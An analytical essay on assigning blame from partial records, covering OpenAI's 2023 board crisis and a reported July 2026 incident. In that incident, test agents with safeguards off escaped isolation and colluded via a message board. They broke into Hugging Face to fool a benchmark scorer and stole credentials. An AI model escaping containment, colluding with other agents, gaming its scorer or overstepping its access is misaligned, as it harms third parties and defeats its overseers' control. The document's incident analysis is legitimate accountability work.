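Famous cases are also a poor sample for estimating how often first verdicts are wrong. Suppose 100 companies have scandals, and the files open in 20 of those cases and confirm the first verdict in 15. Writers will retell the other five, because a historian is unlikely to become famous for confirming what the newspapers reported. Someone who has read only about those five will think first verdicts are nearly always wrong. The first verdict was wrong in only one in four of the opened cases, and nobody knows the rate for the 80 companies whose files stayed shut.

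## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, as the record opened

Records of OpenAI's 2023 board crisis started to become public within two years because Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival AI company, sued OpenAI. Many are still confidential, but those released have weakened several popular explanations of what happened.

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2023 the nonprofit's six-member board still controlled the company that made ChatGPT and could dismiss its chief executive.

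### November 2023: an accusation without examples

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) announced, without giving examples, that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it harder for the board to do its job.

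Brockman resigned the same day. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, soon signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the company for two days. Her replacement, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the board showed evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their seats, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined him.

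A careful observer could already say that the four directors had made the decision and had neither explained it nor prepared for the reaction, though both were part of their job. The observer could also report their accusation against Altman, but had no way to judge it. The staff revolt showed that employees, many of whom stood to make money from a planned share sale, wanted Altman back, but it was not evidence of what he had told the board.

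Others guessed at the board's reasons. Some press reports connected the firing with a secret research breakthrough, and many people assumed that cautious directors had wanted to slow the company down. When Toner formally stepped down at the end of November, she wrote on X that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023). Later evidence mostly supports her denial, though people had reason to doubt it at the time because she had just lost her seat.

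### March 2024: a summary of a review

Taylor and Summers oversaw an inquiry into the crisis. OpenAI (2023) announced that the two had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI published a few paragraphs summarizing the findings, which drew on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents.

According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had described its decision and reasons accurately, had acted within its discretion, and had not expected to destabilize the company. But it also found that the directors had rushed, had not warned key stakeholders, and had neither made a full inquiry nor let Altman answer their concerns. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

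The summary, which many people read as clearing Altman, says only that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. That list omits statements to the board, which the directors had complained about. The directors could also have reported their reasons accurately but been wrong about the facts. And a board may keep a chief executive who has misled it, so conduct that does not mandate removal could still be bad.

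The summary is still some evidence in Altman's favour. The new board had seen the findings when it expressed "full confidence" in him, and its members included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him. Clear proof that Altman had told serious lies would have made it hard for the board to express that confidence. But the new directors got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back, and they had just seen the company nearly collapse without him.

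The summary also weakened the theory that the board had panicked about a dangerous discovery. Observers could now say with some confidence that the old board's process was rushed and incomplete, because the finding was specific and came from lawyers who had interviewed the board's members. But they couldn't attribute the "breakdown in trust" to anyone, since the phrase fits both a deceitful executive and unreasonable directors.

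### Was there ever a written report?

People have often called on OpenAI to release the WilmerHale report. WilmerHale probably never wrote one.

Early coverage assumed that a report existed. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) stated that the lawyers had submitted it that day and that OpenAI had chosen not to publish it. But OpenAI mentioned no report, writing instead that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times". Tech Brew, summarizing a later New Yorker investigation, says the inquiry produced no written report. This is journalism, not sworn evidence, but it fits OpenAI's careful wording better than the early stories do.

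If so, OpenAI has not been hiding a finished report, though it still has not disclosed what the lawyers said in their briefings. The choice to do without a written report is hard to interpret. A company might prefer oral briefings because it feared embarrassing conclusions, or because it was innocent but expected lawsuits, and Musk had filed his first one a week before the summary appeared. Enron's directors published a long report that later investigators could check and correct, while OpenAI's summary gives outsiders very little to check.

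### May 2024: the former directors speak

Toner gave the first detailed account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. For example, she said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund and had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also said that he had lied to other directors to get her removed after she published a paper he disliked, and that two executives had brought the board their own complaints and screenshots.

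She and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that safety concerns made it necessary to replace Altman, and that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

The accusation was now specific enough to test. An observer could say, on Toner's word, that Altman had failed to tell the board about a major product. The depositions showed why it was a mistake to count Toner, McCauley and the two unnamed executives as four witnesses to the same dishonesty.

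### October 2025: where the screenshots came from

In July 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to give Musk's lawyers documents about the firing, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). Sutskever testified under oath on 1 October, and part of his testimony is public in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the three independent directors. It opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever said the directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots, and that "most or all" of those he used came from Murati. He sent the memo in a form that would delete itself. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors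 "disappear".

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about the sources for his memo. He had written that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up programme Altman used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He had also accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, thought about sending GPT-4 Turbo to the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that reviewed models before release. Sutskever had not asked Kwon, and did not know whether the panel had reviewed the model or whether Altman had wanted it to. When asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me".

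He did not withdraw the accusation. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but no facts that changed his view. The memo suggested people for the directors to talk to, and he didn't know whether they had. He also had at least one complaint of his own, that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

The deposition made the firing look much less like the work of outsiders who disliked commercial AI. The complaints had come from Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and through him from the chief technology officer. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

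It also made the evidence against Altman narrower than it had seemed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever relied largely on Murati when they described how Altman treated his executives. They count as separate witnesses only to what each saw directly, such as what Altman told the board.

Sutskever's testimony added material to another theory, that the directors had acted for the rival company Anthropic, but gave it little support. He testified that on the weekend after the firing the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI, and that the other directors were much more supportive than he was, Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute summarized him as saying that Toner had suggested the merger, but in the transcript he says he did not know whether she or Anthropic made the approach. Marketing AI Institute also quotes Toner's reply that she had not arranged the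 call about the merger and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. Outsiders cannot yet settle this disagreement. Even on Sutskever's account, the talks came after the firing, were very brief, and do not show why the board acted.

Sutskever had also sent the directors a memo criticizing Brockman, which Sutskever's lawyers had but had not produced. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) mistakenly described Brockman as the memo's author. Two weeks later, MLex (2025) reported that District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had upheld the order to hand it over and had said the board reviewed it before firing Altman. Until then, outsiders who knew about the 52 pages could easily have assumed they were the board's whole file.

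### Early 2026: thousands of pages

Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of exhibits and parts of the main witnesses' depositions. *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), a selection from The Verge, shows that much of this material concerned matters other than Altman's firing, such as Musk's preference for Microsoft over Amazon as a partner. Musk was suing over OpenAI's turn from charity to business, so his lawyers had mainly collected documents about that. Anyone studying the firing had to rely on the documents that also happened to cover it.

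The excerpts let readers compare the witnesses before they appeared in court, but both sides had chosen passages to help them win motions. No document proved either side's case. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that there was still no "smoking-gun document", and quoted the judge as saying the case depended on whom the jurors would believe.

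### April and May 2026: the witnesses in court

The trial ran for three weeks in Oakland, California. Jurors saw Murati's testimony on video. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports her concern that Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else "completely the opposite". She said he was sometimes deceptive. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, report her saying that he undermined her, avoided controversial decisions, and told people what they wanted to hear, and that these problems continued after he returned. But she had wanted him back, because the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a process that people could trust.

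Toner, also on video, repeated that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) presents this as her example of a wider pattern of secrecy. She said no single act had led to the firing. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described the same pattern, citing resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

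Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before the crisis, said that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" at hearing nothing about ChatGPT before its release. She has children with Musk, his lawyers represented her, and Robertson and colleagues noticed that her answers often differed slightly from her deposition. Her evidence on this point is still useful because it matches Toner's. ChatGPT was at first a modest research preview built on an existing model, so Altman may not have thought the launch important enough to mention. If so, he didn't deceive the board, but he was still at fault for leaving it uninformed.

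Sutskever confirmed his memo in person. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had also talked with Murati about removing Altman "for a long time". In the deposition he had said only that he had been considering it for at least a year, and that he wrote the memo because the directors asked. He explained that he had signed the letter for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* puts his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, so testimony that hurt Altman went against some of Sutskever's own interests. But he and Murati had both left to found competing companies and had been in conflict with Altman at work.

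Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified more about the partnership than about Altman's honesty. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes a claim that Nadella was in close contact with Altman during the crisis and was instrumental in his return and in choosing the new board. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Microsoft was also a defendant, so Nadella had reason to describe it as a partner rather than as a company that controlled OpenAI.

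Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). His best defence rests on evidence other than his own word. The board had relied on unchecked secondhand evidence and had not asked for his side. Two of the people who complained about him then supported his return, and the directors who worked with him afterwards said he was open with them. Some of what Murati described could also be the behaviour of someone who hates to disappoint people and so agrees with each of them in turn. That would still have misled colleagues, but he would be less to blame than if he had planned it.

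| Claim | Who knew it firsthand | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board before launching ChatGPT | Toner and Zilis | Little, though his motive is unclear |
| He told executives contradictory things | Murati; Sutskever, for one episode | He denies dishonesty, and both had disputes with him |
| He lied about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati | Sutskever repeated it without asking Kwon |
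| He lost his job at Y Combinator for similar behaviour | None of these witnesses | Sutskever had it thirdhand |
| The board rushed the firing | Sutskever | Little; Murati and WilmerHale also criticized the process |
| Other directors favoured merging with Anthropic | Sutskever | Toner denies it |

Expert testimony did not strengthen any of these claims. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, told jurors that no board should tolerate a chief executive who released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and lied about it. According to The Mendocino Voice, he was assuming the facts Musk's lawyer hoped to prove. A reader who saw only a headline might think an expert had confirmed the accusation.

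The trial also weakened the claim that the firing had nothing to do with safety. One alleged lie concerned a safety review, and McCauley said the board's ability to oversee the company mattered because the stakes for AI safety were rising. WilmerHale may well be right, though, that the directors did not think any particular product was dangerous.

### What the verdict settled

On 18 May 2026, after two hours or less of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims. She thought there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to Gold and Delouya.

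Musk had three years to bring his main claim. The judge had earlier refused to dismiss the case because Musk offered a timeline that fell within that limit, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. The jurors rejected that timeline and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether its leaders had enriched themselves unjustly, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) also reports.

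Both sides claimed more than the verdict established. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts". Musk called the result "a calendar technicality", which is roughly fair, but he also said Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity, which no court has found. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that Musk planned to appeal.

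A verdict on the merits might not have settled the dispute about candour either, because whether Altman misled his board is a separate question from whether he broke a promise to donors or breached a charitable trust. Lawyers tested the sworn testimony to some extent, but no court has ruled on which witnesses told the truth about the firing.

### A dishonest executive, an amateur board, or a weak structure

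Most accounts of the crisis focus on character. Some portray Altman as a manipulator whom the directors caught, while others portray the directors as amateurs who nearly destroyed a company over office gossip. There is evidence for both. Murati said the problems continued under a new board, as one would expect if they came from Altman. Sutskever thought the process was rushed "because the board was inexperienced".

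The directors' circumstances explain much of what these accounts treat as personal failings, as one would expect from the fundamental attribution error. The independent directors had other jobs and depended on Altman and his staff for information about the company. When they came to doubt him, they had no investigators of their own, so they asked his chief scientist for screenshots. Toner was "used to the board not being very informed", which suggests a routine more than a single deception. The board could dismiss Altman, but it did not control the computers OpenAI ran on, Microsoft's money or the employees' loyalty. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* quotes a podcast in which Altman later called the failure of the board's power to fire him a kind of "governance failure".

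Sutskever's belief that Altman would have shut the discussions down also makes the directors' rush easier to understand. To check the memo, they would have had to question executives who worked for Altman, and any of them might have told him. Secrecy was sensible if Sutskever was right, but if he was wrong, it deprived the directors of their best chance to find out. They could also have questioned Altman just before the vote, when he had little time to react, so the risk of a leak does not fully excuse them for not checking.

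The board's weak structure does not excuse Altman either. A board without staff depends on its chief executive to volunteer information, so Altman had a greater duty to do so than the head of a company with strong auditors and large shareholders. He also had more influence than anyone over what reached the directors. On the present record, it is fair to hold Altman responsible for leaving the board uninformed about ChatGPT, and the directors responsible for acting on evidence they hadn't tested and for having no workable plan for the following week. It is much less certain that he deliberately deceived them. Murati's testimony and Sutskever's experience make it a serious possibility, but the public evidence does not prove it.

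The quality of the board's legal advice is harder to judge. Critics can reasonably ask whether its lawyers told the directors to hear Altman first, to warn Microsoft, or to publish at least one example. The lawyers may have recommended all of this, or they may have advised the directors to say as little as possible to avoid a defamation suit. Privilege over that advice probably belongs to OpenAI, so Toner and McCauley may not be free to reveal it in their own defense.

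### What remains sealed

| Material | Who controls it | What it might settle |
|---|---|---|
| Notes of WilmerHale's interviews, and what it told the committee | OpenAI and WilmerHale | Whether the reviewers thought Altman had misled the board |
| Legal advice to the old board | Probably OpenAI | Why the directors moved so fast and explained so little |
| Unpublished parts of the depositions | The parties and the court | Whether the published excerpts are representative |
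| Records on conflicts of interest | OpenAI | What Altman told directors about his investments |

Outsiders are still trying to get some of this material. In May 2026 a judge in the copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers deposition transcripts from Musk's case, according to MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions*. The order lets more people read the transcripts but does not make them public.

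The same month, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for the records of an audit committee that the new board had set up to review conflicts of interest. Its letter cites press reports that the old directors knew too little about his investments to tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. It also mentions a reported proposal for OpenAI to put about $500 million into Helion, a fusion company in which he had invested $375 million. These are only allegations, but the records could test them better than more testimony about his character. If Altman filed full disclosures before November 2023, one of the complaints against him would be largely unfounded. If the old board had asked for disclosures and he had refused, that complaint would be much stronger.

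## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, judged on a partial record

After the board crisis, outsiders were left arguing about what a few people had told one another. By contrast, they know a great deal about what OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, because computers logged most of the events and another company suffered the damage. They know much less about who at OpenAI made the decisions surrounding those actions.

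That month OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that the test would measure the models' full ability. It ran many copies of the models at once, called agents, and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. But about 1,200 agents shared information on an improvised message board, and between 11 and 13 July about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In an attempt to cheat on the test, they ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories.

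### From the first sign to the announcement

On 26 August OpenAI published its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It names no employees, but it dates the main decisions.

| Date | What happened | Missing from the report |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Whom the team told, if anyone |
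| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Whom they advised, and under what rules |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Who judged whether the repairs were enough |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests | Who approved this, and what they knew |
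| 19 July | Another alarm went off, and responders began stopping the test within six hours | Why no alarm had stopped the attack itself |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were involved | How much it then knew about the signs in May and June |

On 27 June, responders knew about a message board. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or what it meant. This could be what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which information fails to reach people even though nobody hides it, or someone may have decided that the finding was not worth passing on.

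On 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had used and reported it to the software's maker. But by 8 July, agents had found another way through the same service and were back on the internet.

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. That criticism is fair for May and June but less so for July, when OpenAI acted on the warning but did too little.

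Even the length of the delay depends on the end date chosen. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton's technology policy centre, describes a 64-day sequence of failures, from 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down a last leftover version of the prototype. Counting to 19 July, when responders began stopping the test, gives 54 days. The paper's timeline also puts the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages next to the alarm of 27 June, although those figures cover only 8 to 13 July. A reader could easily conclude that the on-call staff had ignored far more than was visible to them at the time.

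### The terms of each inquiry

OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons and is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The May, June and July decisions fall mostly within that review. Outside lawyers helped with the company's response and hired experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist them. OpenAI may therefore be able to claim privilege over part of that work.

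OpenAI is also the only source for most of the timeline. Its admissions are easy to believe, since a company has little reason to invent an alarm that its own staff dismissed. But its statement that leaders did not know about the message board helps the company, so it needs independent confirmation.

The outside inquiry could not provide that support. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the AI safety nonprofit METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, describe spending six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope. The three did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check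 its claims, so the two reports do not corroborate each other about what people at OpenAI decided.

OpenAI could redact anything not already public. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, add that the researchers never got access to the prototype, which ran 95% of the agents. The researchers had over a thousand very long transcripts and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of them, although it was one of the models involved. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". He also said the team's understanding of the agents' goals changed greatly on the last visit, when OpenAI supplied much fuller data. The original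 plan was a single two-day visit, which would probably have produced a less accurate report.

Unlike an air accident investigator with subpoena power, METR needs companies to keep inviting it back. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. But they stand by their substantive conclusions.

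The admission gives readers some idea of which parts of the report to trust. Its damaging findings deserve more trust than its tone and emphasis, because publishing those findings put the researchers' future access at risk. The lack of criticism of OpenAI's managers is almost no evidence in their favor, since the researchers had no mandate to examine them.

The two reports differ on one point. OpenAI thinks the agents went looking for the answers to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The disagreement makes little difference to who was responsible, but it suggests that the outside team reached its own view of the evidence.

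### What came out by other routes

The most important leak concerned the months before the incident. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, reports that two employees had e-mailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters had seen these messages, but the further claim that OpenAI added no security measures is based on accounts from unnamed workers.

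"Ignored" in the headline means that executives answered and carried on. The e-mails are strong evidence that executives knew of the weakness if the employees meant ExploitGym or the system it ran on. If they meant other tests, the e-mails show only how executives treated such warnings. A release date also explains haste over GPT-5.6 Sol better than haste over a prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell.

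*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Pusateri also said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster.

In early October, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the firings to METR or the incident.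 Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and says a manager told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR.

In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they do not believe they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Wang had access to an executive's e-mail for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and understood that senior colleagues supported his work with other companies.

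Both accounts could be largely true. The letter describes internal policies as "being developed in real time" during the investigation, so conduct that was normal in August may have broken a rule by late September. Only the rules and the messages could show whether it did. Nguyen and colleagues find it "telling" that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The letter doesn't support that inference, since it never alleges that OpenAI covered anything up and counts the investigation among its writers' proudest achievements. But the firings may well make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell outsiders.

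The last route was a state government with subpoena power. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI and its parent foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it misled the public about how carefully it ran its tests. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

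These are allegations, and the figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the cases were or how many tests OpenAI ran. The complaint's opening pages also don't define "lost control", and the phrase may be the state's rather than OpenAI's.

The attorney general's office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the figure of 80 came from OpenAI, the company gave the state a total but refused the details. Like most refusals made on lawyers' advice, this one is weak evidence about what the missing files contain.

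*Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Pusateri, responding for OpenAI, said California had singled the company out for problems that other developers share, and that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand them. His statement to the press does not admit or deny the complaint's particular claims, which a formal answer in court would have to do.

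### Did OpenAI find the breach itself?

The complaint and OpenAI's report appear to disagree about how OpenAI learned of the incident. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI writes that its own monitoring alerted it and that it then contacted Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether its data was safe, so it apparently did not yet suspect its own models. The alarm on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of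 those credentials because of the break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI computer during its own investigation.

Hugging Face therefore discovered the break-in, OpenAI discovered its misbehaving agents, and the two companies connected these events by sharing what they had found. The complaint's sentence is accurate about the order of events, since OpenAI learned of its role after the public announcement, but it is misleading if it means that Hugging Face told OpenAI whose agents were responsible. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, wrote on 27 July that the available evidence suggested OpenAI had not known until Hugging Face went public. That reading was reasonable a month before OpenAI published its timeline, and most of it still holds.

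OpenAI's own account reflects poorly on its monitoring. The first Hugging Face secrets leaked early on 11 July, and OpenAI's alarm came eight days later, over different activity. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone on 19 July, the company might have first learned of its part in the attack from Hugging Face.

The complaint's version is in one respect easier on OpenAI than the company's own report. If OpenAI learned everything from Hugging Face, its monitoring was poor, but its managers could say they didn't know. OpenAI's report shows that its staff had already found agents in control of an internal service on 5 July, so the company can't say it only learned two weeks later that it had lost control of them.

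The messages of 17 and 20 July would settle the rest of the dispute. Hugging Face has its own copies, which OpenAI cannot redact. OpenAI presumably considered this when it described those exchanges, which is a good reason to believe its description.

### The models, and the word "rogue"

The models were plainly a cause, though a model cannot deserve blame in the sense that a person can. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, the agents often described the attack as out of scope or unethical, then justified helping their "peers".

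Nguyen and colleagues argue that calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" hides the people who should answer for them. People at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits, so the agents' actions resulted from human decisions. In their view, an investigator who starts by asking why the model behaved as it did "risks building the company's defense for it". They prefer to treat the incident as a conventional safeguard failure, for which companies can be held accountable.

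Much of the evidence supports them. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and setup that its customers get, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. The test was also partly broken. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its staff had seen two of the contributing factors, the message board and the internet access, in May.

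Investigators arguably have to study the model to judge the managers. OpenAI reviewed the prototype's training and found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for forbidden shortcuts, partly because the training sometimes rewarded such probing. This finding about the model's behaviour may be the most damaging one in the report if anyone at OpenAI was watching for such a trend at the time, or should have been. An inquiry into safeguards alone would recommend a stronger test environment but leave unchanged the training that taught the model to look for gaps in it. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from a policy institute, accordingly attributes the incident to advanced capabilities combined with gaps in both alignment and control.

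Calling the model "misaligned" can correctly describe the cause, but it becomes an excuse when investigators don't go on to ask who trained the model, who decided to test it without safeguards, and who let the tests resume.

### The staff on call

OpenAI describes only the on-call staff's mistake in any detail, so they risk taking the blame for everyone else. They traced an alarm to the right test and advised that the run could continue. Judging such alarms was their job, so they had some role responsibility.

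How much blame the people who gave the advice deserve depends on facts that OpenAI hasn't published. The tool that raised the alarm may also have raised dozens of false alarms that week. Models are supposed to act like hackers in ExploitGym, so signs of hacking during a run may have looked like a normal part of the test. The person who received the advice may have made the decision.

OpenAI says it will define which behaviour requires escalation, make clear who has the right to pause a test, and build tools for stopping one quickly and completely. These plans suggest that the staff who responded to the incident had little to guide them and lacked such tools, although companies often improve rules that were already adequate.

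Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because the attack came from new runs started after 7 July. Telling senior leaders about the message board could have made more difference, since they would have known about it when the question of resuming came up. The sighting in May might have mattered most. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the July message board had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. If someone had closed both in May, the prototype might never have learned to set up message boards. Nobody outside OpenAI has examined what happened that month.

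### Leaders with names

Sam Altman was the first leader officials named. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August and in the same sentence referred to the company's "complete lack of oversight". Two days later, OpenAI's report described alarms, responders and repairs, which means that the company had oversight but it failed. That is a different fault from having no oversight, and it implicates different people.

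According to 杨, the employees who spoke to the New York Times said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. If so, Brockman and Stuckey probably had role responsibility for the safety of the tests. But unnamed employees' accounts of who usually makes such decisions can't establish who made this one. A chief executive who delegates security also remains responsible for choosing the people who handle it and for checking on their work.

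OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July matters most for culpability. In its defence, OpenAI had rebuilt the service and closed the known hole, and even the software's maker did not know about the next one. But agents had just taken over an internal system in pursuit of a test score, and closing one hole did nothing about their tendency to look for another.

OpenAI could also have monitored its test of hacking ability with programs it already had, which read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them mainly on internal coding work. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim rests partly on hindsight, because OpenAI improved the system after studying the incident. Still, extending the programs to the test was a plausible idea in early July.

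Whoever approved the resumption therefore bears considerable responsibility, but nobody outside the company can yet say who it was. If that person had read the employees' e-mails or knew what the responders had found on 27 June, resuming without better monitoring was reckless. If they knew only that engineers had found and fixed a fault, it was an ordinary misjudgment, unless their position required them to ask how the agents had got so far. Not knowing about the message board excuses the leaders only if reasonable questions after 5 July would not have uncovered the board.

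### A culture of speed?

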